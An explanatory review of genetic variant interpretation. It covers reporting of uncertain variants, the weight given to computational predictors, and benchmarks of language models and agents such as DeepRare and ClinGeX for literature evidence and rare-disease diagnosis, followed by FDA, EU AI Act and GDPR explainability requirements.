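Mighton and colleagues recommend reporting a VUS when it is relevant to the symptoms that led to the test. They generally advise against reporting one from population screening, from newborn sequencing without other abnormal findings, or as an incidental result. The Bayesian formula shows why, since a strong score plus an independent moderate piece of evidence gives a 0.90 probability that the variant is pathogenic if the prior is 10%, but only 0.45 if it is 1%. Exceptions to this advice, mostly for variants near the top of the uncertain range, include carrier screening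 when the person's partner has a pathogenic variant in the same gene.

The statement also asks laboratories to:

- name the tier (high, middle or low) of each uncertain variant on the report and explain the terms
- draw attention to likely explanations, and move low-tier variants to a separate section or, for some tests, leave them out
- say which follow-up could change the classification, such as testing the parents
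- update reports when a classification changes, giving priority to variants that leave the pathogenic or benign classes
- send classifications and the evidence behind them to ClinVar, including for variants they did not report.

Laboratories that do not yet use tiers may wait for version 4.0, which will set the point ranges. In the pilot, variants with 4 or 5 points were in the high tier and those with 0 or 1 were in the low tier. On that scale, a strong prediction could by itself move a variant from the low tier to the high tier. The change would not affect the patient's treatment, but it could determine whether anyone tests the parents.

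The working group surveyed 828 people in 43 countries, mostly clinicians or laboratory staff. Most respondents supported nearly all the recommendations. The 36 patients and patient representatives generally wanted laboratories to report uncertain variants in more situations than the professionals did, but these 36 came from advocacy groups and may not be typical.

### How much should a prediction count?

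The case for giving predictors more weight is that calibration has replaced guesswork with measured odds. Bergquist and colleagues add that critics often fault predictors because they cannot settle a diagnosis alone, though almost no other kind of evidence can either. Predictors can also score nearly every missense variant, including those seen in only one person whose relatives are unavailable. Limiting all scores to supporting evidence would discard information about these patients.

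Some geneticists feared that the new thresholds would assign strong evidence to too many variants. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* tested this on the genomes of 300 people with rare diseases. The median person had one rare missense variant with strong evidence of harm, and no one had more than four. An analyst can manage that number, but finding such a variant is ordinary, and many presumably have nothing to do with the person's illness.

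The argument for caution is based on how the odds were estimated. The calibration set excluded uncertain variants and those on which laboratories disagreed, so the thresholds come from variants that are easier to classify than the ones analysts need help with. Some of the labels may also be partly based on earlier predictors' scores. And an average threshold can't identify genes where the model fails, such as myocilin for AlphaMissense.

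ClinGen currently lets a calibrated score count as strong evidence of harm but requires independent support before a variant is classed as likely pathogenic, which seems about right. The margin in ClinGen's odds offers some protection against overconfident labels, and the cap on the combined weight of the score and PM1 removes the most obvious double counting. The draft's treatment of benign variants is harder to defend, because a wrongly dismissed variant may never get a second look. Requiring more than one supporting prediction before calling a variant likely benign would be safer.

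A laboratory should record the predictor, its version and the raw score, as Pejaver and colleagues advise, whatever weight it gives the score. Otherwise nobody can tell later which classifications depended on a threshold that has since changed. Laner suggests starting from the assumption that the variant is harmless and trying to disprove it, and never adopting a classification from software such as VarSome or Franklin without checking the evidence behind it.

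## Checking language models that read papers and patient records

A predictor's score can't determine a variant's class on its own, and much of the other evidence is in published papers and patients' records. Reading them is slow. Murugan estimates in *Accelerating Variant Interpretation with Large Reasoning Models* that a hard variant takes about 80 minutes to interpret. Developers have used medical language models for this reading and for two related tasks.

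| Job | What goes in | What comes out | How an error reaches the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting evidence about a variant | The variant's name, papers, the rules for counting evidence | Numbers of patients, results of experiments, citations | The variant gets the wrong points and ends up in the wrong class |
| Ranking genes or diseases | Symptoms, sometimes with candidate genes or a VCF file | A ranked list, often with reasons | The true cause is too low on the list for anyone to read, or a wrong answer leads to the wrong test |
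| Drafting reports | Classified variants and their evidence | Text for a clinician or family | The person signing the report overlooks a wrong sentence, and the doctor acts on it |

Extraction errors may be the hardest to notice. An analyst who sees "six eligible patients" would have to reopen the papers to discover that two of the patients are siblings. *Evidence Aggregator* (2025) describes a Microsoft tool for this kind of extraction. The tool starts from a gene and gathers the literature on its rare-disease variants.

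To test gene ranking, *Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models* gave models a patient's symptoms and 5, 25 or 50 candidate genes, and asked for a ranked list with probabilities. *RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) describes a much earlier use, in which language-model agents search a hospital's entire record system for patients who may need sequencing. If such a system overlooks a child, that child may not be tested.

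### Counting patients in the literature

The ACMG/AMP code PS4 applies when a variant is significantly more common in patients than in people without the disease. To apply it, an expert normally reads each paper that mentions the variant and counts the unrelated patients who have the disease. Murugan's team at Baylor College of Medicine tested whether language models could do this, using 281 publications on 128 variants in 58 genes that experts had already curated.

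The team first had a model summarise the PS4 rules from ACMG and ClinGen's expert panels. Five models then took each paper, looked for the variant and counted the eligible cases. The results for finding the variant were:

| Model | Missed, of 268 papers that contained the variant | Wrongly reported, of 13 that did not | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 1 | 97.9% |
| o3 | 6 | 0 | 97.9% |
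| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 0 | 97.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (smaller) | 12 | 4 | 94.3% |
| o4-mini (smaller) | 18 | 0 | 93.6% |

These accuracies are less impressive than they sound, because nearly every paper contained the variant. A program that always answered "found" would have scored 95.4%, more than either of the smaller models. The share of variants missed is more informative. It was about 2% for the large models and 4% to 7% for the smaller ones.

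Old names for variants caused some of the misses. A 1998 paper lists a variant in the cholesterol gene *LDLR* as D461H. Its modern name is p.Asp482His, because the old numbering leaves out the first 21 amino acids. GPT-5 and Gemini matched the two names. Claude Sonnet 4 included D461H in its list of names to search for but reported that the variant was absent.

Counting patients was harder, and the large models agreed with the experts 85% to 90% of the time. Typical errors were counting relatives as separate patients, linking a patient to the wrong disease, misapplying the guidelines and counting people whom an earlier paper had already described. In one subtle case, a paper described 14 people with colorectal cancer who carried a particular *MUTYH* variant, but the disease in question is recessive and 13 of them had only one copy. Gemini correctly applied the guideline, gave a count of zero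 and flagged the case for expert review.

These errors accumulate when the evidence is spread over several papers. If a model has an 88% chance of counting the patients in each paper correctly and its errors are independent, it will get all the counts right in a set of four papers only about 60% of the time (0.88⁴ ≈ 0.60). Overcounting is the more dangerous error for a patient with a harmless variant, because it adds points towards classifying the variant as pathogenic. Models of this quality are useful for finding the right papers and table rows, but an expert should still check each patient the models count. All five models are more than a year old. Newer ones may well do better, which a laboratory could check by rerunning a benchmark like this one.

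*Integrating 730,947 exome sequences with clinical literature improves gene discovery* used language models to extract links between genes and diseases from PubMed abstracts, and recovered 95.7% of the definitive links in an expert database. The models also produced 1,961 strong links that the database lacked. Some of these may be discoveries and others mistakes, and we can't tell which from the recovery rate.

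### A language model inside a rule-based classifier

OtoVCE, the program for hearing-loss variants, gives its language model, DeepSeek-V3, a narrower role. A conventional rule engine classifies each variant first, and the program uses the model only if the result is uncertain. Software then searches five literature sources and passes the results to the model with a published rubric for grading laboratory experiments. The model returns a strength for each of three kinds of evidence (experiments showing damage, experiments showing no damage, and patient counts), along with the supporting papers. The rule engine adds these to the rest of the evidence and assigns the class.

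Ye and colleagues report that OtoVCE had an AUC of 0.997 on 1,885 recently classified variants, but its protein model alone had an AUC of 0.993, so the language model contributed little. To measure what the literature added, they switched off the protein model's rules and ran the program on 8,096 variants. The AUC was 0.965 with the rule engine alone and 0.976 with the literature evidence. Sensitivity rose by 5.5 percentage points at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of benign variants. Ye and colleagues call this gain modest and say it would not by itself justify a new framework. The language model is cheap, though, at $0.0004 per variant.

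The prompt strongly affected the results. When the researchers told the model how the variant probably damaged the protein, the evidence strengths it assigned separated harmful from harmless variants with an AUC of 0.715. With the same papers but without that hint, the AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

The hint also adds to OtoVCE's double-counting problem, because it comes from the same protein model that already contributes points. The language model assigned moderate or stronger patient-count evidence 8.8 times as often with the hint as without it. Knowing how a protein fails should not change how many patients the model counts in a paper, so an expert should check a sample of these counts before a laboratory relies on them.

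### Language models against Exomiser

Laboratories had software for ranking genes and diseases long before language models. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes the most widely used program, Exomiser, which filters a patient's variants by rarity and predicted harm, then ranks the genes by how closely the patient's symptoms match known diseases and animal models. The UK's Genomic Medicine Service uses Exomiser.

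The largest direct comparison, *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri et al., 2026), tested Exomiser and seven language models on the same coded symptoms from 5,213 published cases, with no genetic data. Exomiser ranked the correct disease first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the best language model, o1-preview. Exomiser ranked it in the top ten in 58.5% of cases, and o1-preview in 36.8%.

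This result is a weak guide to current models, because the ones tested date from 2023 to early 2025. The format also favoured Exomiser, which works from coded symptoms, whereas a language model can use a doctor's full notes. The researchers include members of the Monarch Initiative, which developed Exomiser. But the test left out DNA data, and analysing that data is Exomiser's main strength. Reese and colleagues note in an earlier version of the paper that, with sequence data, Exomiser ranked the correct gene first in 82.6% of 4,877 diagnosed cases from the 100,000 Genomes Project.

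Newer systems combine both approaches. *aiDIVA* (Boceck, Laugwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses conventional models to reduce tens of thousands of variants to ten, then GPT-4o to select the three most likely to be causal. Another model then merges all the rankings. On cases from the team's own hospital in Tübingen, aiDIVA ranked the causal variant first more often than Exomiser and three other tools did. In 1,014 cases that were solved after GPT-4o was trained and whose causal variants were new to the main databases, aiDIVA placed the causal variant in the top three 93.3% of the time.

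Most of that performance came from the conventional models. GPT-4o moved the causal gene into the top three in 299 of 362 difficult cases, but dropped it from the top three in 193 of 2,528 easy ones, a net gain of 106 cases. Adding each variant's likely effect and number of copies to the prompt returned the causal gene to the top three in 88 of those 193 cases. Overall, the language model put about 5% more causal variants in the top three. A laboratory that adds a language model should therefore keep the original ranking visible, so that an analyst can see what the model has moved down.

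*RareLens* (2026) tested a specialised language model against 11 others, including GPT-5, on 8,567 cases. The model's top five diagnoses included the correct disease in 79.6% of cases at the first visit, and in 96.1% once test results were available. It beat all 11 models, but the paper did not compare it with Exomiser, so the result does not show whether language models have overtaken conventional software at diagnosing from symptoms alone.

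### Agents that choose their own tools

An agent is a language model that decides which programs and databases to use, and in what order. DeepRare, a diagnostic system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and its partners, accepts free text, coded symptoms, a VCF file or any combination of these. A central language model sends subtasks to specialised agents, which analyse symptoms and variants and search papers, guidelines and past cases. The central model proposes diagnoses, searches for evidence for and against each one, and starts again if it rejects them all. DeepRare returns a ranked list of diagnoses with reasons and references.

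Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* that DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in an average of 57.2% of cases from coded symptoms alone, compared with 33.4% for the next best method. Its results ranged from 78% on 40 cases taken from research papers to 29% on 1,875 cases from a Boston hospital. Hospital records are closer to what a clinic would give the system, so 29% is the more realistic figure.

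When also given exome data, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 69.1% of 168 patients at a Shanghai hospital, against 55.9% for Exomiser, a difference of about 22 patients. Its first choice was also correct more often than that of five experienced rare-disease physicians on 163 cases (64.4% against 54.6%). The physicians could search the internet but saw only a list of coded symptoms. They could not examine patients or ask them questions, which is much of what a specialist does. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) welcomes DeepRare's design but notes that its clinical impact "remains to be proven".

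Some of the same researchers built ClinGeX, which covers more of a laboratory's work. Its language model uses 105 "skills", which are written instructions for single tasks such as applying a guideline, searching a database or running a calculation. For each request, the system selects the relevant skills and any others they depend on, then carries them out step by step.

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, tested ClinGeX on 223 cases that databases released after the comparison models were trained. It matched the experts' classification for 89.9% of variants, but only 53.0% of questions about whether a gene causes a disease. Across three tasks, it averaged 71.7%, compared with 45.7% for the best competitor.

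The team also tested whether ClinGeX helped people. Forty-five professionals worked through 135 real cases, some without AI, some with the general chatbot DeepSeek and some with ClinGeX. An expert panel judged whether each final answer was substantially correct.

| Task | No AI | With DeepSeek | With ClinGeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying ACMG/AMP criteria to a variant | 22.2% | 15.6% | 51.1% |
| Interpreting a rare-disease case | 28.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% |
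| Making a treatment decision in cancer | 31.1% | 20.0% | 64.4% |

ClinGeX roughly doubled the share of correct answers, and participants estimated that it cut the median time for applying the criteria from 60 minutes to 15. This is the best evidence so far that a language-model system can improve genetic interpretation. But about half of the ClinGeX-assisted answers on the criteria were wrong, and each percentage in the table is based on only 45 answers.

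In a later one-month trial, 11 senior professionals used ClinGeX on tasks they chose, without letting it influence patients' care. They fully adopted its conclusion in 70 of the 96 analyses they reported on. This shows that they found it useful, but not that its conclusions were correct.

Zheng and colleagues also evaluated drafted reports, which few studies have done. Nine experts compared reports from ClinGeX and two other agents without knowing which system had written each one. They judged 74.9% of the ClinGeX reports usable without substantial revision, over 40 percentage points more than for either of the other agents. A laboratory would still have to find and correct the remaining quarter.

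### Where errors come from and what reduces them

Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist. Boceck and colleagues found that GPT-4o occasionally did this, and suspect that it contributed to some wrong rankings. The main remedy is retrieval, in which software finds real documents and passes them to the model. It works best with an automatic check that each citation exists. In OtoVCE, all 3,185 PubMed identifiers the model cited were real. The search also has to cover the right sources. *Precision Grounding*, a paper on automatic variant summaries, warns that a general web search may miss specialist databases.

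Retrieval does much less to prevent misreading. The Baylor models had the right papers and still miscounted patients. Ten specialists scored DeepRare's references on 180 cases and found an average accuracy of 95.4%, so about one reference in twenty was faulty. DeepRare's developers present this figure as experts' agreement with its reasoning, but *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) explains that it measures the accuracy of the references. The figure does not show whether the stated reasoning produced the ranking.

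People misattribute evidence too. During the ClinGeX trial, a clinician assessed a variant in the gene *LRP6* for which a ClinVar entry cited an affected family. ClinGeX found that the family carried a different *LRP6* variant, so the clinician left that evidence out.

A model can also give different answers to the same question. Boceck and colleagues ran each of 200 cases through GPT-4o five times. The correct gene was in the top three in all five runs for 87% of the easier cases, in some runs for 6% and in none for 7%. For the harder cases, the figures were 82%, 5% and 13%. Repeating a question is a good way to find unstable answers but not consistently wrong ones, which were more common in this study.

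A model's knowledge also goes out of date. GPT-5's training data ended in September 2024, over a year before Murugan presented the Baylor results. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate that 260 to 280 rare genetic diseases are discovered each year. Retrieval can supply newer papers, but the geneticist Nephi Walton told the National Academies workshop that models can give more weight to information that appears often than to information that is more accurate. An old claim repeated in many papers may therefore outweigh a recent correction. aiDIVA's top-three rate was 97.4% on older cases and 93.3% on newer ones. Outdated knowledge in GPT-4o may explain part of the drop, but the newer variants were also missing from the databases that aiDIVA's other models use.

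A company that hosts a model can replace it without changing its name, so a laboratory's results could change without warning. Reese and colleagues recorded dated versions of the OpenAI models they tested. Ye and colleagues used DeepSeek's public service under the general name "deepseek-chat", which makes their work harder to repeat exactly. Using a fixed version prevents unannounced changes, but answers can still vary between runs. None of these studies measured how much accuracy changes after an update. Rerunning past cases regularly, not only before planned updates, would help a laboratory notice unannounced ones.

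A model that runs on the hospital's own computers stays fixed and protects privacy, because patients' data stay in the hospital. Zhao and colleagues used only local models for the records from their two Chinese hospitals. When Boceck and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with local versions of Llama 3.1, aiDIVA became slightly less accurate but still outperformed the other tools. Laboratories that prefer a hosted model can withhold the exact positions of variants and send only the gene, the likely effect and the number of copies.

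People usually check a model's output to catch the remaining errors, but how well this works depends on the information they have. In the ClinGeX study, professionals who used DeepSeek were free to reject its suggestions, yet they did no better overall than those without AI. Checking is especially important in unsolved cases, because language models often fail to recognise that a case has no answer yet.

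Researchers from OpenAI and Boston Children's Hospital used a stricter procedure in a study of 376 unsolved cases, published in June 2026. LabMedica's *AI reasoning model generates diagnostic leads for unresolved rare disease cases* reports that a suggestion counted as a diagnosis only after clinicians reviewed the evidence, a CLIA-certified laboratory confirmed a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant, and the care team told the family. These checks guard well against false diagnoses, but they can't identify a cause that the model never suggested.

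### Patients who arrive with a chatbot's suggestion

Patients don't wait for this testing before using language models. Walton described three people who didn't, including a mother who had spent ten years looking for a diagnosis for her child. She told him she would have preferred the specialists to use a language model during the appointment, because she would have felt more confident that they had the best information.

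Will Greene, whose son has the genetic disorder Prader-Willi syndrome, told the same workshop that he uploads his son's medical data and his notes from appointments to AI models. He uses the models to help manage growth hormone doses and look into unusual test results. He acknowledged that privacy matters but said "quick answers matter more" to families managing a rare disease.

Walton concludes that clinicians need the same tools as their patients, or they will miss diagnoses and lose patients' confidence. The argument is strong, because no doctor can know all 10,000 or so rare genetic disorders. But a chatbot helped all three patients he describes. If a chatbot suggested the wrong disease to other patients, they may never have reached his clinic, or may have had a negative test that nobody connected with a chatbot, so these cases can't show how often such advice is right.

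How patients describe their symptoms also affects the models' answers. In an older NIH study, *Leading AI models struggle to identify genetic conditions from patient-written descriptions*, models were less accurate when everyday language replaced medical terms, though seven of the ten still did better than Google searches. If a patient brings in a chatbot's suggestion, the clinician could therefore ask what the patient typed, correct the description and compare the suggested disease with the examination findings before ordering a test.

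Walton also warned that a model's answers can be convincing enough to make clinicians doubt their own knowledge. He suggested that language models should gain supervised experience in clinics, much as new doctors do in a residency. He also suggested that the profession should decide whether to expect no errors from the models or just fewer than people make.

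## What explanation the law and clinicians ask for

A clinician who doubts a model's convincing answer needs a way to check it, and the usual demand is for an explanation of the model's output. "Explanation" can mean four different things, and a product can provide one without the other three.

### Four explanations of one variant

Suppose that AlphaMissense gives the boy's *ATP1A3* variant a score of 0.93, which is worth 2 points under ClinGen's calibration.

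A **method description** covers how the developers built and tested the model. For AlphaMissense, it would include the training data and ClinGen's calibration. It helps an analyst decide whether to use the model, but because it is the same for every patient, it does not show why this variant scored 0.93.

The **reasons for one result** are the parts of the input that raised its score. One reason might be that related proteins in other species almost always have leucine at this position. Such an explanation is faithful only if it gives what actually raised the score, and it can sound right without being faithful.

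A **biological mechanism** describes what the variant does in the body. *ATP1A3* codes for part of a pump that moves sodium and potassium across the membranes of nerve cells. Proline tends to kink a protein chain, so replacing leucine with it could damage the pump, which would fit the boy's attacks of paralysis. A geneticist could write this explanation without any model, and it could be true even if AlphaMissense gave the high score for some other reason.

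An **evidence record** lists what supports the classification and where each item came from. For the boy, it would include the read counts, both parents' results, the population database and its version, the AlphaMissense version and score, the points for each item, and the name of the person who signed. Another laboratory could use the record to repeat the classification and find any step it disagreed with.

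If software prints a paragraph about the sodium pump beneath a score, a reader may mistake it for the reason behind the score. Similarly, DeepRare's accuracy on references applies to its evidence record, not to the reasons for its rankings.

### What the FDA means by a reviewable basis

Under criterion 4 of the US exemption for decision support, a professional must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation. The table shows the kinds of information the FDA recommends that makers provide, and its last column applies them to an imaginary program that reads the boy's signed report and lists follow-up options for his neurologist.

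| Item | What the maker should provide | For the imaginary program |
|---|---|---|
| Intended user | The purpose, the professionals who will use it and the patients it is for | Neurologists treating children with a reported genetic finding |
| Inputs | What information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it matters and how good it must be | The variant, its class and the report's date, from a signed report only |
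| Method | A plain-language summary of the general approach, such as expert opinion, statistics or machine learning | "Compares the finding with published treatment guidelines" |
| Data and validation | Who was in the data, whether the development and validation sets were independent, and what clinical studies found | How many patients had *ATP1A3* disease, their ages and ancestries, and any untested groups |
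| Patient-specific knowns and unknowns | Relevant facts about this patient, and any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs | The variant is new in the boy; his latest seizure record is missing |

Most of the list consists of a method description and an evidence record, and none of it requires a model whose inner workings a person can read. The method summary may simply describe a machine-learning approach, in as much detail as suits the user, and the recommendations are the same for simple and complex software. Makers may also take a different approach if it still lets the professional review the basis.

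However, the FDA's examples go somewhat further. In one, software reads a patient's medical record, including her latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options for her doctor. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the label states its purpose, users, patients and outputs. The doctor has enough time and training to assess the studies behind it. It still fails criterion 4, for three reasons:

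- The doctor cannot tell which information the software takes from the record or the radiologist's report.
- The label does not show whether the development and validation data were independent, or how the cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups.
- The doctor cannot see which key variables influenced the recommendation.

The last reason concerns this patient's result, so describing the method well would not be enough. A maker could satisfy it without explaining the whole model, for example by showing that breast density and an earlier biopsy affected the result most. This explanation would help the doctor only if it were true, and the guidance does not say how a maker should prove that it is.

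The FDA can also be strict about sources. It rejects a program that ranks depression treatments, partly because users cannot see the full reports of the studies the program relies on. By that standard, a genetics program that showed only the abstracts of the papers it relied on might fail too.

Software for urgent decisions also fails, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. This uncertainty matters for newborns in intensive care, whose doctors may want a genetic answer within days. One of the FDA's examples of an urgent prediction looks only 24 hours ahead,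 so a result that takes days might not count as time-critical, but a maker could not be sure.

Most genomics software analyses sequence data and so remains a device even if it meets criterion 4. The list is still a good specification for a laboratory choosing a tool. An AlphaMissense score alone does reasonably well on method and validation, since both are published. It does badly on patient-specific unknowns, because an analyst can't tell from a score of 0.93 that the variant is in a gene where the model often fails.

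### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes AI in medical products that need an outside body's approval under EU device or diagnostics law. VarSome's Class C platform would therefore probably count as high-risk.

Article 13 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret and properly use the output. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A maker whose model cannot give reasons for individual scores therefore seems able to comply by describing its method thoroughly.

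Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. For a genomic result, a laboratory director must know that a "most likely" tag is a ranking and not a classification, and must be free to reject it. UPMC's staff, for example, downgraded the boy's *MAPK8IP3* variant despite its tag.

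Article 86 gives some people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers only decisions that rely on systems listed in the Act, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and health insurance pricing. Medical devices become high-risk by another route, so the article would not entitle the boy's parents to an explanation of why the software tagged his variant. They might have that right if an authority used a listed AI system to refuse him publicly funded care.

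These duties are still changing. In a June press release, *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament announced simplification measures that keep the law's main provisions. The revision delays some requirements, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. In September the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing bodies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a separate reform of device law could take medical devices out of the Act.

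The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies and gives genetic data special protection. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect a person. Such decisions can use genetic data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. People subject to them have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, note that this could mean anything from one generic sentence to an account of every step. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, add that the GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in Recital 71, which is not binding.

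The EU's Court of Justice has since interpreted the binding text as requiring more. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A genetic equivalent would be telling the boy's parents that the laboratory would not have upgraded the *ATP1A3* variant if his father had carried it too.

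Article 22 usually won't apply when a specialist reviews the evidence and signs the report, because the decision isn't fully automated. But in *SCHUFA* (2023) the court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself if a lender relied heavily on it. A patient could make a similar argument about software that determines which variants anyone reads. No one knows whether a court would accept that argument, and a laboratory that adds its own filters, as UPMC does, would have a good counterargument.

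### What geneticists want to see

Studies mostly show that genetics professionals want to see the evidence and judge it themselves. For *AI-Enhanced Sensemaking*, Mastrianni, Twede and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 of them and designed a prototype AI assistant with six. The prototype gathered papers about a gene and at first showed only those that matched the patient's symptoms, which the analysts disliked. One didn't trust the assistant to do the matching, and another found it hard to understand the gene with some papers missing. Most wanted to see all the papers and then apply their own filters.

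They also wanted to know whether a colleague had checked each entry, and who had changed it and why. One analyst worried that colleagues' corrections would hide how often the AI was wrong. These are requests for a better evidence record, and a laboratory could meet them without knowing how the language model works.

There is little direct evidence about what explanation laboratory directors want from AI. The closest is *Insights on improving accessibility and usability of functional data*, a 2024 survey of 190 people who interpret variants, of whom 23% were laboratory medical geneticists. It asked about data from laboratory experiments on variants, not about AI. In Brotman Baty Institute's *From Data to Diagnosis*, which appears to describe the same survey, one of the researchers says respondents were sceptical about being told exactly how to use such data and wanted it in a standard form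 so that they could evaluate it themselves. They would probably also be sceptical of an AI model that gave a conclusion about a variant without evidence they could evaluate.

Clinicians who use AI to analyse patients' faces care about the method too. In *Workflow analysis and evaluation of a next-generation phenotyping tool*, a study of Face2Gene, 9 of 15 interviewees said transparency would help them accept AI and 6 named the training data, while 10 named data protection, the most common answer. One said transparency helped even though they could not always understand everything. Hallowell, Badger and colleagues (2022), in *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, interviewed 20 people, most of whom developed or worked with similar tools. The interviewees based trust on a tool's reliability and accuracy, and on whether they trusted the people behind it.

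A method description has to suit readers who know little about AI. Berkstresser, Ledgister Hanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical genetics*, surveyed 215 US genetics clinicians and trainees, and 83% of those who answered said they lacked sufficient knowledge of AI in their field. About half of the clinicians first said they never used AI in the clinic, but only about a quarter still said so after a short tutorial on which common tools contain it. Clinicians can hardly ask for an explanation of a model's output if they do not know a model was used, so a report should at least show where AI was involved.

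Asking people what explanations they want does not show which ones help them. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help by having 31 medical geneticists diagnose 18 children from photographs, first without AI and then with it. Eighteen of the geneticists saw only the model's prediction. The other 13 also saw which parts of the face had influenced it.

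| Change after seeing the AI's output | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | +5.6 points | +3.1 points |
| Accuracy, when the AI was right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Accuracy, when the AI was wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Confidence, when the AI was wrong (scale of −2 to +2) | −0.06 | −0.15 |

The explanations did not improve accuracy, and wrong predictions misled both groups about equally. More than a third of the ratings for the highlighted images were the lowest possible. Confidence fell slightly more when the explanation accompanied a wrong answer, which might mean it prompted some useful doubt, but the groups were too small to tell. The researchers also chose images so that the AI was wrong on a third of them. The study is about faces, so it is only indirect evidence about variants.

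### What patients and the public want

Two large exercises seem to disagree about whether the public values explanation. Van der Veer and colleagues ran two citizens' juries in England, with 36 members in total. Each jury heard expert witnesses over five days and then chose between three AI systems. One gave full explanations but was less accurate than human experts, one gave partial explanations and was as accurate as the experts, and one gave no explanation but was more accurate than them. For diagnosing strokes, 86% chose the most accurate system. For matching kidneys to patients, 92% did, and one juror compared a match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Only 25% chose the most accurate system for job recruitment and 22% for criminal justice.

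Ploug and colleagues surveyed 1,027 Danish adults, who repeatedly chose between imaginary hospital AI systems. A physician's responsibility for the final decision accounted for 46.8% of the influence on their choices, explanation 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8% and performance 6.6%.

The study designs explain much of the difference. Every system in the Danish survey performed at least as well as a doctor, so choosing an explanation never meant accepting worse care than usual. The researchers say that including worse systems would probably have changed the weights. The jurors, by contrast, had to give up accuracy to get an explanation. The two results are consistent if people want good care first, and an explanation once they can count on good care.

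Neither exercise dealt with genetics. For *Analysis of public perceptions on the use of artificial intelligence*, Harrison, Lynch and colleagues (2024) held focus groups on AI in genomics with 34 Australians. After the discussion, 30 of them were comfortable with AI analysing their genomic data. Participants generally wanted the results checked or periodically audited, usually by a human professional. One admitted that wanting a person to check a better machine was emotional, not logical. The group was small, and the researchers recruited it through a children's research institute's Facebook page, so it may have been unusually favourable to genomics. Still, the participants' wish for a human check matches the Danish emphasis on a responsible physician.

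### Should explanation be required at all?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that high-stakes decisions need models that people can understand directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation added to an opaque model cannot match it completely, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which cases those are. She also argues that when the data consist of meaningful features, understandable models are not generally less accurate.

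Variant classification already follows much of Rudin's advice to use understandable models. In the ACMG/AMP points system, anyone can check that evidence worth 4 points and evidence worth 2 add up to 6, which is enough to call a variant likely pathogenic. An opaque predictor supplies only one of the scores in that total, and its points are capped. Replacing the predictor itself with an understandable model would be harder. Rudin's claim that understandable models can match the accuracy of opaque ones is most convincing for tables of features such as age and blood pressure. AlphaMissense and Evo 2 work from long sequences, and no short set of rules is an obvious substitute for them.

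In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues instead that regulators should care more about whether a system is reliable for a particular task than about whether anyone can explain it. He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that medicine has often gone wrong by trusting a plausible mechanism over careful testing.

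The boy's case supports London's warning about mechanisms. Before the father's sample arrived, a geneticist could have written a believable account of how the *MAPK8IP3* variant caused the illness, since that gene also fitted the symptoms. But the comparison with aspirin is imperfect, because researchers can give the same drug to thousands of people, while many variants turn up in only one person. For those variants, a laboratory can test a predictor only on other variants, and the result may not carry over. AlphaMissense's results did not carry over to the glaucoma gene myocilin.

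In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam emphasise testing, as London does, but their target is current explanation techniques, which they argue cannot justify decisions about individual patients. A highlighted image shows which areas influenced a model's output but not whether the model used them sensibly, and people tend to fill the gap with what they already believe. They would rely on thorough validation instead, and keep explanation techniques mainly for developers looking for faults. The results of Sümer and colleagues fit this criticism well.

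Besides validation, a variant analyst needs to know what information the model uses. Even with a well-validated score, an analyst who adds points for a mutational hot spot that the score already reflects counts the same evidence twice. The method description should give this information, because a highlighted image or a paragraph about mechanism would not help the analyst avoid the error.

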